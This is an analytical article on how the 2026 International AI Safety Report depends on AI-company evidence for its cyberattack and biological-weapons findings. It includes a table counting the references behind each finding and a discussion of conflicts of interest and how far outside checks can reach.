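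The asterisk is a rough guide. At least six of the 32 marked cyber sources come from firms that mainly sell security products, such as CrowdStrike and Dragos. These firms have more reason to make attacks look frightening than to promote a chatbot. But publications by the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry consortium, have no asterisk, and neither do two papers on the biological tools AlphaFold and AlphaMissense written largely by Google DeepMind staff. The review by Peppin and colleagues has none either, because only a minority of its authors were at the AI company Cohere.

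The report has no mark for government sources. Twelve of the unmarked cyber references are publications by public bodies, four each from Britain, the United States and the EU. Three of the British ones come from the AI Security Institute, which helps run the report's secretariat.

A total also doesn't show how much depends on each source. The table shows how many references Bengio and colleagues give where they make or explain each finding in the 2026 edition.

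| Finding | References | With an asterisk |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks | 5 | 5 |
| An intruder automated 80 to 90% of an operation | 1 | 1 |
| AI is good at finding software flaws | 7 | 2 |
| AI cannot reliably complete long attacks | 4 | 1 |
| AI lacks the numerical reasoning to break encryption | 2 | 0 |
| Models approach or exceed experts on several weapons-related tests (chart) | 4 | 4 |
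| A model gave substantial help on proxy tasks for acquiring a biological weapon | 1 | 1 |
| A model outperformed 94% of virology experts | 1 | 0 |
| Practical barriers still hinder novices | 3 | 0 |

Several of the most worrying findings rest on company evidence alone, while the reassuring ones come mostly from academics and other outsiders. Without the marked sources, the claim of "strong evidence" that attackers use AI would lose nearly all its direct support. The biological section would keep the virology result and its main verdict of uncertainty, but would lose the only study it cites that found substantial uplift.

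This pattern does not prove that companies made the report alarmist. A company gains publicity when it describes its model as powerful, but it also invites regulation and may have to pay for stricter safeguards. Companies' reviews of drafts do not explain the change in the biological finding either. Bengio and colleagues list 14 companies that reviewed the January 2025 edition, and OpenAI, whose published tests of o1 did most to change that finding, is not among them.

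### Evidence that only companies have

The main defence of these sources is that nobody else could have supplied the evidence. Only Anthropic can search its records for accounts that asked Claude to write malicious code. A university can measure whether a public model answers dangerous questions, but it usually cannot test a model before release or switch off its safety filters. Without company evidence, the writers would have had little to report on how attackers use the leading closed models.

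Bengio kept companies out of the drafting and review of the interim edition "to avoid conflicts of interest", but he still cited their research because they were doing much of the work on risk. The findings were therefore not independent of the companies, even before he invited them to submit evidence for the January 2025 edition.

Outside research can be out of date even when it is free of commercial interest, because academics often test models that are months or years behind the ones a developer is about to release. The statements that AI could not complete long attacks or break encryption relied mostly on unmarked papers, and those statements were among the first to go out of date. One of the studies behind the claim about long attacks dates from 2023.

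A stronger objection is that companies disclose too little about some of the evidence the report cites. The interim edition promised to cite "only high-quality sources", and its criteria included a clear description of methods and an open account of their limits. Some company evidence in the 2026 edition falls short of this, notably Anthropic's biological weapons trial and its account of the November 2025 intrusion. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that companies report biological tests in varying detail and sometimes withhold the results as too sensitive. But the asterisk on a source shows readers only who produced it, not whether anyone else has been able to check it.

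The UK AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos and the National Cyber Security Centre's reports of AI-assisted attacks have since provided some outside evidence. The finding that attackers use AI no longer depends on the companies' word, but the biological uplift result still does, because no outside team appears to have repeated Anthropic's trial.
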